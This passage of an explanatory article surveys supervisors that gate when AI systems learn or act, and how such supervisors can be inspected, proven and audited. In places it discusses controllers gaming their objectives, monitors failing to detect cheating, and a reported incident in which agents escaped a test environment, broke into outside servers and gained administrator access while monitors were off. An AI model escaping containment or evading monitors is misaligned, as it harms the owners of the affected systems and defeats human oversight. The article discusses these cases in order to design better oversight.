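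The metacontroller's job was to find the controllers and the switching times without anyone labelling the goals. At each step it does the following:

1. An encoder reads the base model's activations and proposes a code z̃, a short list of numbers that stands for a goal.
2. A switching unit produces a gate value β between 0 and 1.
3. The gate mixes the proposed code with the previous one.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code into a controller U, which alters the base model's activations.

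The third step follows the equation

z_t = β_t · z̃_t + (1 − β_t) · z_{t−1}

Suppose one entry of the previous code is 2 and the proposal for it is 10. With β = 0, the entry stays at 2 and the model continues towards its current goal. With β = 1, it becomes 10 and the model changes goal. With β = 0.5, it becomes 6, a mixture that may not correspond to any goal. The equation allows such mixtures, and the loss did not directly reward the gate for staying shut.

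The loss combined the error in predicting the recorded agent's next action with a penalty, weighted by α, on proposed codes that departed from a standard random distribution. The penalty was necessary because the encoder received a summary of the whole recording during training, including the future, and could otherwise have passed on the actions to be predicted. This penalty also favours infrequent switching. When the gate is shut, the proposal has no effect, so it can follow the standard distribution and incur no penalty. Sending information only when the goal changes therefore lowers the prediction error with the least penalty.

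After training, the gate was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the recorded agent changed goals. Kobayashi and colleagues describe its match with the true goal changes as essentially perfect, even for the ant, which moves continuously, without obvious breaks. The codes also kept their meaning in new layouts. For example, a code for "go to blue" still worked when blue was somewhere else and took more or less time to reach.

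### Training both networks together

Kobayashi and colleagues then repeated the training without freezing the base model, so that both networks minimised the same loss. For most values of α, the gate opened once at the very start of the sequence and never again. The loss was as low as it should have been, but the gate was useless as a switch. This failure resembles the collapse in which a single option runs for a whole episode.

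The paper explains the difference by how much the prediction improves as the metacontroller sends more information. With a frozen base model, there is a point where a little more information makes the predictions much better, and the switches match the goals there. A wide range of α values leads to that point. With joint training, there is no such point.

One plausible mechanism is that the two networks develop a private code. The encoder has information about the whole recording, so it can compress the entire plan into one message at the start, and a base model that is still training can learn to decode it. A frozen model can't adapt and responds only to the goals it already represents, one at a time, so the metacontroller has to send a new message whenever the goal changes.

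This is the most direct evidence so far that a supervisor can benefit from separate training, but it covers only two networks that share one loss, and freezing the base model is just one way to train them separately. The evidence also doesn't show that a supervisor must be separate in every respect. The metacontroller has its own weights, but it learned by reducing the base model's prediction error, and after training it gets all its information from that model's activations. It also steers the model towards goals and has no signal to stop the model from acting.

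### Comparison with standard reinforcement learning

The switch helped the agent learn new tasks, which required visiting more locations in new orders. The agent received a single reward, and only if it completed the whole sequence. Kobayashi and colleagues first tried training the base model with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. Choosing its actions one at a time, the model completed a task by luck about once in a million attempts, so a run of a million episodes would yield about one reward on average, far too few to learn from.

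Their alternative, internal reinforcement learning, freezes both the base model and most of the metacontroller. A new policy replaces the encoder, which needs information about the future that is unavailable at this stage. The policy outputs a code, the base model carries it out step by step, and the policy outputs another only when the gate opens. A threshold on the gate's value determines whether it is open or closed.

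The search becomes much smaller. Suppose a task requires four goals in the right order and the policy can choose from eight each time. Random choices then succeed once in 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts on average. Working out which choices earned the reward is also easier, because there are four of them instead of perhaps a hundred movements.

Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes:

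| Method | What differs |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Explores one action at a time |
| CompILE, an earlier method | Learns its sub-policies from the recordings, without a pretrained model |
| Metacontroller with the gate always open | Chooses a new code at every step |
| Metacontroller trained jointly with the base model | Switches only once, at the start |

The version with the gate always open is the most informative. It also completed some tasks at the beginning, so its codes were good enough to find rewards, but it lacked the timing, and its success rate did not rise from there. The results cover 30 runs for each method, from three metacontrollers for each of ten base models, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

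The size of the advantage depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks from reusable goals that the base model had already seen agents reach. The tasks also had sparse rewards and long sequences, the conditions under which exploring one action at a time does worst. Kobayashi and colleagues caution against reading too much into results from such a controlled setting, and leave larger models and tasks to future work. Writing a legal brief or repairing a program may not divide into goals as cleanly as walking to blue and then to red, in which case there may be no correct switching times for a gate to learn.

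### Fixed limits on a trained controller

Several designs from 2026 combine a trained supervisor with rules that training cannot change. *BriLLM-MetaPred* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a separate controller network that determines when a small part of the model may learn. The model has slow weights, which hold what it learned in training, and fast weights, which adapt to the current text. The program resets the fast weights when the next text begins.

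The controller's telemetry consists of summaries, such as average activity, recent prediction errors and the remaining budget for updates. For one important measurement, the program copies the model's internal state, runs the copy forward by one step and by several steps, and measures how far the two results differ. The controller then chooses six settings, including whether to take this measurement, whether to update the fast weights and by how much, and how strongly to correct the model's state.

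Liu and colleagues separate the two networks in training by stopping gradients at the controller's inputs, so the controller's training can't alter the model to produce more convenient telemetry. They argue that without this separation, the controller could exploit the self-measurement to game its objective. The controller learns through PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change a policy. Its reward is the improvement in the model's internal predictions and consistency, minus a penalty for the measurements, updates and corrections.

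A set of hard rules then overrides the controller's choice with a default action in certain conditions, such as during a warm-up period, when the budget has run out, or when a quick estimate of the measurement has not passed a calibration check. The operating mode adds another limit:

| | Train | Frozen | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | Change | Fixed | Fixed |
| Fast weights | Change | Fixed | Change |
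| Controller's weights | Change | Fixed | Fixed |
| Corrections to the model's state | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

In the adaptive mode, meant for use after release, the controller's rule no longer changes. Although the rule was learned and not written by hand, the controller then works like a hard-wired supervisor.

The design is more convincing than the results. Liu and colleagues compared the frozen and adaptive modes on an early version of the model. In the adaptive mode, 1,056 updates of the fast weights and 528 corrections lowered the average loss from 8.512188 to 8.512103, about 0.001%, while peak memory use rose from about 112 to 175 megabytes. A separate experiment switched off the updates and corrections throughout training. Perplexity was 36.66 without them and 36.70 with them, well within the variation between runs. The complete model reached a perplexity 11–18% lower than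 a GPT-style model of the same size, but the comparison did not match compute, and the models' whole architectures differ. No experiment compares the trained controller with a simple fixed schedule.

At least one of the hard rules was a useful safeguard. In the same early model, the quick estimates had an average relative error of 0.653, above the permitted 0.5, and the calibration rule suppressed 64 corrections that relied on them.

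*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) describes a robot meta-controller with a constraint built into its training. The meta-controller supervises a two-jointed arm whose friction depends on its recent movements. An ordinary formula calculates the force for each joint. The meta-controller reads a short history of the arm's motion and only sets the formula's gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it responds to errors. A shield restricts the meta-controller to gains that keep a measure of instability, called a Lyapunov function, decreasing.

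The study compared its own small attention network with a deeper Transformer in the same role. The small network reduced the tracking error by 12 percentage points when the friction's memory was short, and by 19 when it was about as long as the history the network could read. When the friction's memory was long, the advantage disappeared. Four of the small network's ten training runs failed in this case, either because training diverged or because the meta-controller set the same gains whatever the arm was carrying. At most one in ten failed for the Transformers. An earlier set of five runs had suggested an advantage in this case too, but the ten runs did not confirm it.

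The constraint is also not entirely fixed, because the Lyapunov function is a trained network. The guarantee depends on whether that network measures stability correctly. Even a perfect shield would not have prevented the second kind of failure, since gains that ignore the load can still be stable.

### Learning when an agent should use its memory

A trained supervisor can be very small. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, built one for language-model agents that keep notes on earlier tasks. Such agents usually consult their notes every time, although an old case that merely looks similar can mislead them. The supervisor chooses one of four actions for each new task:

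- answer without any notes
- add records of similar past cases to the prompt
- add general guidance drawn from past cases
- write new guidance from the retrieved cases and then use it

The supervisor's telemetry consists of a constant and eight numbers that describe how relevant, reliable and varied the retrieved notes are. For each action, a linear formula predicts the reward from these numbers. The supervisor controls what enters the agent's prompt and part of what enters the agent's notes, while the language model's weights never change.

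One version selects actions by Thompson sampling. For each action, the program draws a random value from the plausible range for that action, then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose it has tried guidance often, with an estimated value of 0.60, and past cases only a few times, with an estimated value of 0.50. The draw for guidance will be close to 0.60, but the draw for past cases could easily be 0.40 or 0.70. The program therefore sometimes tries past cases, but less often if they keep failing. Older results gradually lose weight because the notes change as the agent works. If each result kept 99% of its weight from one task to the next, it would have about 37% of its original weight after a hundred tasks.

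Zhao and colleagues tested the supervisor on four sets of tasks with four language models, and it had the highest first-attempt success rate in 11 of the 16 combinations. They also tested a hand-written supervisor with fixed thresholds on the retrieval scores, and a version of the learned supervisor that stopped training halfway through the tasks. The table gives first-attempt success with GPT-5.2. The learned supervisor's figures are for Thompson sampling, except on BigCodeBench, where they are for a related method, LinUCB.

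| Tasks | No notes | Hand-written rule | Learned, frozen halfway | Learned throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge (conversation) | 52.8% | 64.5% | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| BBEH (reasoning) | 33.3% | 45.6% | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 48.1% | 47.4% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.8% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.8% |

Learning helped, but the hand-written rule already achieved most of the gain on three of the four sets. On MultiChallenge, the rule even beat the supervisor that had stopped learning halfway. Each of the two learned versions beat the rule in 11 of the 16 combinations. Choosing the better version for each combination after seeing the results raises the count to 14, but this overstates the benefit of learning. The margin on SWE-bench Verified is under one percentage point, too small to mean much.

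Another test kept the notes the same but varied how actions were chosen, and found that the notes helped only when they were selected well. An agent that always read both kinds of notes solved 48.8% of the software repairs at the first attempt, fewer than with no notes. An agent that chose at random solved 53.0%.

The supervisor learns quickly because the agent receives a score after every task, but its reliance on these scores is also its main limitation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that late or infrequent feedback would make its updates noisy, and that a sudden change in the type of task could make the notes and the learned rule outdated. The supervisor also sees only the result of the action it chose, so if past cases happen to fail a few times early on, it may avoid them for a long time before discovering that they would have worked.

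## The case for and against a hard-wired supervisor

Dupoux and colleagues give their supervisor, System M, a rule that never changes during the life of the system it controls. That system has two learning components, System A and System B.

System A learns by observation, building a predictive model of sensory input. Infants learn about faces this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and can no longer tell monkey faces apart. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as children do when they roll and crawl before they can walk.

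Each system makes up for a weakness in the other. System A cannot choose its own data and has trouble telling causes from coincidences, but System B can help by turning the eyes towards something that System A predicts badly. System B needs a very large number of attempts, and System A can help by giving it a compact description of the scene and a prediction of what an action would do.

A child who copies a playmate has to switch back and forth between watching and trying. System M makes these switches by opening and closing the paths between the senses, Systems A and B, the muscles or motors, and an episodic memory that stores past experiences.

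In 2022, LeCun, who co-authored the design, had already proposed an architecture that combined a learned model of the world with planning and had a central component called the configurator. Dupoux and colleagues describe the configurator as a way to specify tasks flexibly. System M mainly determines when the system learns and from which data.

### What System M reads and switches

System M's telemetry comes in three types:

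- Epistemic signals describe how well the learning systems are doing. Examples are prediction error, confidence, novelty and the rate of learning.
- Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for important things in the environment, such as a direct gaze or an object rushing closer.
- Somatic signals come from the body, and include pain, hunger and tiredness. A robot's battery level would be an equivalent.

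Its control signals also come in three types. Input selection determines which data reach the learning systems. Loss and reward modulation changes how strongly they learn and what they are trained to achieve. Mode control determines whether each system is learning or only running, and where its output goes.

Sleep involves all three types of control:

| Path or setting | Awake | Asleep |
|---|---|---|
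| Senses to System A | Open | Shut |
| System B to the muscles | Open | Shut |
| Episodic memory to Systems A and B | Open when needed | Open |
| Source of learning | Mostly current experience | Replayed experience |

During non-REM sleep, the brain replays recent experiences at high speed and sometimes in new combinations. Researchers have linked this replay to forming lasting memories and to generalisation. A sleeping animal therefore has its action gate shut and its learning gate open, the reverse of a deployed chatbot. A robot could use the same settings while it charges, practising on stored experiences without risking a collision.

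Other signals change fewer settings. Pain interrupts what an animal is doing, switches it to quick reactions, and can cause lasting learning from a single event. An unexpected outcome attracts attention, speeds up learning, and encourages exploration. Dupoux and colleagues collect these examples from research on humans and animals to show what System M's table of rules might contain.

### How a fixed rule could come about

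The argument for keeping this table fixed depends on three claims:

1. The signals that System M needs are simple to compute.
2. An optimisation program can find a good rule by trying many versions over many simulated lives.
3. Advanced forms of learning, such as learning from a teacher, can run under a fixed rule.

The second claim explains why a hard-wired rule need not be written by hand. Dupoux and colleagues propose an optimisation with two levels, modelled on development and evolution. The inner level is one simulated life:

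A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

φ is a set of numbers that serves as a genome. It specifies the starting state of Systems A and B and all of System M. At each step i, Systems A and B change through experience in the environment Env, under the control of M. M has no index i because it stays the same throughout the agent's life.

The outer level runs many such lives and searches for the best genome:

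φ* = arg min L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

The loss L measures how well the agent did over its whole life of K steps. People write L and build the environments, and the optimisation has to find everything else.

Suppose φ contains a threshold for prediction error above which the agent stops watching and starts to explore. The outer loop might run a thousand lives with the threshold at 0.3 and a thousand with it at 0.5, then keep the better value. The threshold never changes during an agent's life, so the resulting rule is as fixed as an engineer's braking rule, but it may be much harder to understand because nobody chose it for a stated reason.

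### Whether simple signals are enough

Many signals that guide animals are crude. According to Dupoux and colleagues, newborns' preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. A detector for such a pattern needs very little computation, so an outer loop could plausibly find one.

Simulations of foraging hawkmoths support the use of a simple signal. *Learning Actionable Information Landscapes for Multimodal Active Sensing in Hawkmoths* (2026) compared several rules for switching between exploring a flower and exploiting what the moth had already sensed. Switching based on uncertainty led to faster learning and more successes than random exploration or switching at a fixed time, both on funnel-shaped flowers and on flat flowers marked with a cross. But on funnel-shaped flowers with altered curvature, switching at a fixed time, which uses no signal, had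 about the same success rate as switching based on uncertainty.

A small set of signals can also guide the choice between reacting quickly and planning ahead. The supervisor's inputs in *When to Plan* (2026) include an uncertainty estimate, the distance to the goal and its own previous action. In all five test domains, it beat every strategy that always used the same amount of planning. In four of them, it ended up using only two of its available actions. But this supervisor learned its rule, and the strategies it beat never switched, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would have worked as well.

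A signal that is easy to compute can still mislead, as surprise did when it steered language models towards lies. A fixed rule makes this problem worse when the environment changes. Suppose a robot inherits the T-shaped face detector because it worked in simulated homes. In a warehouse where many boxes have a dark T printed on them, the detector would keep drawing the robot's attention to the boxes, even if System B learned that they are not worth approaching.

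Dupoux and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but substitutes such as play and curiosity drive their daily behaviour. When those substitutes no longer fit the environment, animals can develop addictions or harm themselves. The researchers expect artificial agents with similar signals to have similar weaknesses.

A rule that could change during life might correct such a mismatch, but other people could then make the rule worse by controlling what the agent experiences. The fixed reference model in the experiments on false claims had the same trade-off. Users could not shift it, but it also resisted true corrections.

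### Signals from untrained systems

Another difficulty is that System M gets its epistemic signals from Systems A and B, which have hardly learned anything at the start of life. Their estimates of their own errors and uncertainty may therefore be badly wrong. Systems A and B in turn need System M to direct their learning.

A hard-wired rule might make an agent explore whenever its prediction error exceeds 1. A new agent predicts everything badly, so it would explore all the time. Years later its error may rarely exceed 1, so it would hardly explore even when something important had changed. The surprise gate that Swamynathan tested had a similar weakness, because every token at the start of a text was surprising. A rule based on the rate of learning would be less sensitive to the overall level of error, but it would still need reliable measurements.

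The proposed solution is to optimise the starting states of all three systems together. Early generations of agents would face simple, predictable environments, and later generations would face more varied ones. Agents would then be born with roughly calibrated signals, much as animals are born with nervous systems that already have much of their structure. The proposal is coherent, but it makes the outer loop's task harder because it must optimise three interdependent systems at once.

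### The price of a simulated life

ANML, the image classifier with a second network as its gate, already uses two levels on a very small scale. It was trained over 20,000 short "lives", with 400,000 updates in total, and its gate stayed frozen during the final test. This is good evidence that a rule found in an outer loop can be useful when it stays fixed afterwards.

System M would need far longer lives. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that the outer loop would have to run millions of them, each with millions of data points. Even one million lives with one million data points each would total 10¹² data points, 2.5 million times the number of updates in ANML. Calculating gradients through a whole life, as ANML did, also becomes impractical over millions of steps. Without such gradients, the outer loop has only one score per life for determining which parts of the rule were responsible.

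Chance makes each score less informative. Suppose a new version of System M raises the final score by 1 point on average, while luck makes the scores of individual lives vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the outer loop runs n lives with each version, the standard error of the difference is

√( 2 · 10² / n )

Reducing the standard error to 0.5, half the real improvement, takes 800 lives with each version. If each life covers one year and the simulator runs a thousand times faster than real time, a life takes about 8.8 hours, and this one comparison would use about 14,000 hours of machine time. Testing both versions in the same simulated worlds would remove some of the luck, but the search would still involve a great many comparisons.

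The simulator also has to be realistic. For example, a rule selected in worlds without social partners would respond well to a teacher only by chance. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their design a blueprint. They report no experiment with it, and think that broad, fully autonomous learning is probably decades away.

They list existing work that covers parts of System M, but some of it supports a different kind of supervisor. Their examples of mode control include the spaceship planner by Hamrick and colleagues and the option-critic architecture, which both used rewards from the tasks themselves to learn when to switch. These systems show that switching can help, but not that an outer loop can select the switching rule before the agent begins to learn.

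### Learning new ways to learn

Dupoux and colleagues concede that a fixed System M may look extreme, because people pick up new methods of learning throughout their lives, for example at school. But they argue that two advanced forms of learning need only the switches that System M already has.

Learning through communication starts with a trigger, such as a pointing finger or a direct gaze. System M responds by routing whatever the teacher is highlighting to System A or System B, and sets the strength of learning according to how far the learner trusts the teacher. Learning through imagination takes more steps:

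1. System M switches Systems A and B from learning to running.
2. It replaces the input from the senses with material from memory.
3. It sends System B's actions to an internal simulation instead of the muscles.
4. If an imagined attempt succeeds, it switches learning back on for that attempt.

The reply works for many study habits. Suppose a student discovers that testing herself works better than rereading. Closing the book and trying to recall a page is an action, so System B can learn to do it, and System A can learn from the mistakes she makes, without any change to System M's rule.

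A fixed rule can still allow flexible behavior. For example, the rule "learn more from people you trust" can stay the same for a lifetime while the learner keeps revising her opinion of whom to trust. But that flexibility comes from the telemetry, which the learning systems now help to produce. If someone wins the learner's trust and then deceives her, System M will follow its rule and let her learn from the deception. Fixing the rule therefore matters less when more of the telemetry is learned. By the four tests of separateness, such a supervisor has its own rule but little independent information.

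The agent cannot change a hard-wired switching rule. If the rule shuts off learning whenever prediction error is low, the agent cannot make it use another signal and can restart learning only by acting in ways that produce larger errors. Kalaitzidis (2026) makes this limit a central criticism in *The Evaluation Trap*. He argues that truly autonomous learning would include revising the criteria for switching, whereas System M only chooses among modes that were fixed before birth.

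How serious this criticism is depends on what the system is for. A household robot may never need to revise its switching criteria, and its owner may prefer that it can't. The criticism has more force against the larger aim of building a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. Even there, Kalaitzidis relies on a particular theory of self-regulation that defenders of the design need not accept. He also offers no experiment in which a self-revising supervisor does better.

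### What the proposed tests would miss

Dupoux and colleagues suggest judging a complete system by how quickly it learns compared with people. One test would count the attempts it needs to learn a new video game, and another would count the hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. They would test System M separately on how efficiently it switches between modes in a changing environment.

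Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure only results. A system that followed an engineers' schedule could learn the game as quickly as one that chose its own modes, and get the same score. He proposes comparing the system with externally controlled versions, and cutting feedback paths to see whether its learning depends on them.

Someone who only wants a fast learner can judge a hard-wired supervisor by its results. The objection is stronger when the question is whether such a supervisor is better than one that can change. An experiment could compare two agents that differ only in whether System M may revise its rule, and reverse the meaning of one signal halfway through. For example, novelty might at first indicate things worth learning and later only noise. If the fixed agent kept pursuing novelty while the other stopped, the experiment would show a disadvantage of the fixed rule.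 Adding a condition in which an adversary controls the signals would show what protection the fixed rule provides.

### One network without a supervisor

The alternative to both kinds of supervisor is to have none. A single network would learn from its final results when to update itself, when to act and when to ask for help. The best argument for this approach is that a separate supervisor discards information. Let x be everything the network represents about a situation, s the telemetry computed from it, and R the eventual benefit of a control signal a. Then

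E[ max E(R | a, x) ] ≥ E[ max E(R | a, s) ]

where each maximum is over the available control signals. The best possible rule that uses x is at least as good as the best possible rule that uses only s, because it could always calculate s and ignore the rest.

Suppose two equally common situations produce the same prediction error. In one, the data are new and learnable, and an update gains 2 points. In the other, the data are corrupted, and an update loses 3. A supervisor that reads only the error cannot distinguish them. Allowing updates in both would lose half a point on average, so its best policy is to block both and gain nothing. A network that can recognise the corrupted data would update only in the first situation and gain 1 point on average.

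This is essentially why Cursor trained its Tab model to withhold suggestions instead of adding a filter. Dupoux and colleagues also cite work in which language models learned to switch between a quick response and a longer search. In both cases, one network makes the decision using all the information it has, and designers don't have to guess in advance which signals matter.

The inequality assumes that the telemetry contains nothing beyond x, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor with its own distance sensor or access to a trusted source. It also compares the best possible rules, while training may find a much worse one. For example, when Kobayashi and colleagues trained a switch together with the network it steered, the switch became useless.

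Learning when to update weights is harder than learning when to act or ask for help. An action or request often produces a score within seconds or days, but the value of a weight update may become clear only after thousands of later updates. A single network therefore has much the same problem of distant consequences as the outer loop.

A single network can also lock itself into a mistake. If it wrongly learns to freeze its weights in a certain kind of situation, it can't make the update there that would correct the mistake. A separate supervisor can reopen the learning gate after a set time, as Ran's rules do when stress stays high for very long. The case for a single network is therefore strongest for deciding when to act or ask, where feedback is quick and errors don't stop further learning. It is weakest for the learning gate and for any decision that has to hold even when the network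 is wrong.

### Attempts to build System M in 2026

At least two projects from 2026 claim to have put System M into practice. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) describes an addition to language models meant to let them learn one subject after another without forgetting the earlier ones. An optional self-regulation layer predicts the model's next internal state and scales each weight update according to the prediction's error. It also freezes parts of the model that have settled. Ganguli presents the prediction as System A and most of the rest as System M. The project has no System B because the model only reads text and never acts.

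The test trained a model of about 398 million parameters on prose, then Python code, then mathematics, using a billion tokens of each. Forgetting, measured as the average relative rise in perplexity on the earlier subjects, was 1.1% with the self-regulation layer and 6.0% in an older version of the design, a reduction of 81%. But the older version also differed in other ways. Forgetting was 3.9% in a matched model that lacked only the self-regulation, so adding it reduced forgetting by 71%.

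The perplexity scores of the two matched models, where lower is better, put this result in a different light:

| Stage and subject | Without self-regulation | With self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Python, before training on it | 20.35 | 19.95 |
| Python, just after training on it | 12.84 | 15.93 |
| Python, at the end | 13.82 | 16.24 |
| Mathematics, at the end | 49.61 | 52.16 |
| Prose, at the end | 37.67 | 36.55 |

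The self-regulated model lost only 0.3 points on Python after moving on to mathematics, compared with 1.0 for the other model. But it had gained only 4.0 points from its Python training, compared with 7.5. It forgot less partly because it had learned less, and it finished worse on two of the three subjects. Training a model without self-regulation at a lower learning rate would show whether the layer does anything beyond slowing learning.

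Another pair of runs, using a simpler version of the underlying design, gave more favourable results. The layer measured when parts of the model had settled but did not freeze them. Forgetting fell from 2.3% to 1.5%, and the two runs' final scores on prose and mathematics were within 0.1 points of each other. This suggests that freezing may account for much of the lost learning. All these results come from a single random seed. Ganguli shares the mechanism only with people who sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the supervisor's rule is fixed.

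*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes a more open approach in Operon, a toolkit for building systems of language-model agents. Its "watcher" sorts telemetry into the same three types as System M. Epistemic signals come from a monitor of novelty and uncertainty, the somatic signal is the remaining computing budget, and a detector of suspicious behaviour replaces species-specific signals. After each stage of a task, the watcher can repeat the stage, repeat it with a stronger model, or stop the whole task.

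One of its rules stops a task when interventions exceed half the number of stages, so a task with ten completed stages would stop at the sixth intervention. The rule draws on a finding by Hao and colleagues that failed runs of multi-agent systems needed more routing decisions than successful ones, for example an average of 9.4 compared with 7.3 on planning tasks. Those averages are close, so a limit on interventions will probably stop some tasks that would have succeeded.

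The watcher can also learn from experience. When no fixed rule calls for an intervention, it looks up similar past cases and recommends whatever worked most often. This is a practical compromise between a hard-wired supervisor and a trained one, since experience can add interventions but cannot cancel those the rules require.

The watcher does only part of System M's job, because it controls what agents do and never changes a model's weights. There is also less evidence for it than for the rest of the toolkit. Banu demonstrates the three interventions in an example program, but its main results table covers other components, such as the repair of badly formatted output. The novelty monitor has so far run on artificial stand-ins for the text representations it would use in practice, and its thresholds still need to be calibrated on real tasks.

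## Inspecting and auditing a supervisor

Nobody outside the TFGN project can check how its self-regulation layer decides, because Ganguli shares the mechanism only under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing the mechanism would allow inspection, which means reading how a supervisor decides. Verification and auditing are other ways to check a supervisor. Verification means proving that the supervisor has a certain property in every case the proof covers. In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions checks the supervisor's record and is accountable for the findings.

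A switch might cut the power to a robot arm when a person comes within a metre. An inspector can read the program and find the one-metre limit. A verifier can prove that every distance reading below the limit produces a stop signal. An auditor reading last year's log might find that the night shift turned the switch off fourteen times. The proof would still be valid, because it doesn't cover whether the switch is on.

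### Why a separate supervisor might be easier to audit

A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can read off from them what it will do. A separate supervisor looks like a better place to start, for three reasons:

- It has few inputs and outputs, so a person can understand its rule.
- It makes distinct decisions, which a program can log.
- Those decisions settle what matters, namely whether the network changes, acts or hands a case over.

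If all this were true, an auditor could ignore the inside of the network. Each claim holds only in part.

A supervisor with few outputs can still have many inputs. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-controller that has only two possible decisions but bases them on two long lists of numbers that encode pieces of text. An inspector could not look up the meaning of any single number in those lists.

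A short list of inputs doesn't help an auditor much if the controlled network produces them. Suppose a deferral gate reads only the network's confidence, and the network is 97% confident about an X-ray it has misread. The log will accurately show a confidence of 0.97, a threshold of 0.90 and the decision to answer, so the auditor will find nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable.

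A supervisor can log only what happens while it is switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI had not activated its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations. Even a perfect audit of their log would therefore have found no trace of the escape.

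Simple rules can also behave in unexpected ways once they are part of a loop. For example, a rule might check a doctor's backlog every hour, defer 30 cases to her if fewer than 20 are waiting, and otherwise defer none. If she reads 15 cases an hour and starts with an empty queue, the backlog at the end of each hour is 15, 30, 15, 30 and so on. After the first two hours, the rule defers cases only every other hour, so two identical X-rays that arrive an hour apart get different treatment. The time of day is not part of the rule, so an inspector who read it without simulating the queue would probably miss the pattern.

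Finally, even a switch that works correctly can permit bad actions. Rao and Advani point out, for example, that the program that checks the training manager's proposals enforces limits but cannot judge whether the changes within them are good. Limits on single steps also do little to restrict the total change over many steps. If a manager may at most double the learning rate each time, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024, as long as the result stays inside the absolute range.

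### Checking every row of a rule table

The most thorough inspection is possible when the rule has a limited number of input combinations. Consider a learning gate with four yes-or-no inputs: whether the claim is surprising, whether it has a trusted source, whether the last regression test failed, and whether any of the update budget is left. The gate applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

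1. If the claim has a trusted source, update.
2. If the last regression test failed, freeze.
3. If the claim is surprising and some budget is left, update.
4. Otherwise, freeze.

The designer wants the gate never to update after a failed test. The gate has four yes-or-no inputs, so a short program can run it on all 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In four of the eight combinations with a failed test, the claim also has a trusted source, and the gate updates because rule 1 comes before rule 2. Swapping the two rules removes the fault, and a second run over all 16 combinations confirms it.

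The method depends on the table staying small. Ten inputs with ten levels each produce ten billion rows. If the gate has memory, such as one that has to stay shut for 100 steps after closing, the table also needs the gate's internal counter as an input. The program then has to follow the gate from state to state, because a property like "never opens twice within 100 steps" concerns a sequence of states.

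### Proving a property of a switch

A proof can cover inputs that no program could list. Suppose a developer wants a model that keeps learning never to move further than a distance D from the last version that people approved. The distance is the length of the vector w − w₀, where w₀ are the approved weights. The switch adds up the sizes of all the updates so far, calls the total d, and permits an update of size u only if

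d + u ≤ D

The proof takes three steps:

1. At the start, d is 0, so the limit holds.
2. If the limit holds and the switch permits an update, the new total is d + u, which the condition keeps at or below D. If the switch blocks the update, d stays the same.
3. The weights can never be further from w₀ than the sum of the steps they took, so the distance also stays at or below D.

With D = 1, the switch permits updates of 0.4 and 0.5 and then blocks one of 0.2, since the total would be 1.1. The guarantee holds for any network and any data, including data from an attacker, but the rule is stricter than necessary. If the second update is in exactly the opposite direction to the first, the weights end up only 0.1 away from the approved version. Measuring that distance directly would permit more learning under the same guarantee.

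The proof assumes that the switch measures each update correctly and that no other program can write to the weights. The larger problem is that the proven property may not serve its purpose, because nobody knows in general how much a network's behaviour can change within a given distance. Even a small D may allow a harmful change. The proofs for action gates have a similar problem, because an action that keeps the system recoverable can still be a poor one.

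### What a log entry needs

If a log contains only decisions, an auditor can count them but can't judge them. An adequate entry has at least six fields. The table shows an example entry for the gate that compares a claim with the original model's belief. Here, the claim is that the company has moved to Oslo.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and its source | Gap of 6.8, calculated by the original model | What the supervisor measured, and whether the controlled network supplied it |
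| Rule version | Gate 3.2, with a fingerprint of the program file | Which rule applied that day |
| Threshold | 6 | How close the decision was |
| Decision | Hold back | What the gate did |
| Override | A named reviewer released the claim after checking the company register | Who changed the decision, and why |
| Outcome | Two other sources confirmed the claim within 30 days | Whether the decision was right |

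It is easy to leave the source of the telemetry out of a log. In the pilot where this gate held back 46% of true claims, the wrong model had calculated the gap, and a log of the gap alone would not have shown this.

The outcome is the hardest field to fill in, because an action blocked by the gate has no outcome to record. The entry should therefore mark the outcome as observed, estimated later by a reviewer, or unknown.

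A supervisor that reasons can also log what it expects to happen, which prevents it from inventing a flattering explanation afterwards. Rao and Advani's manager recorded its predictions and when to check each one. A fixed script later used the telemetry to check whether the setting had the predicted effect and whether the network's performance then developed as predicted. In the experiment with the small text model, both predictions were correct for 5 of the 9 interventions, only one for 3, and neither for 1.

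The log also has to be out of the network's reach. Diario TI reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents eventually gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends keeping records of what agents do in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them later.

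### Replaying a log

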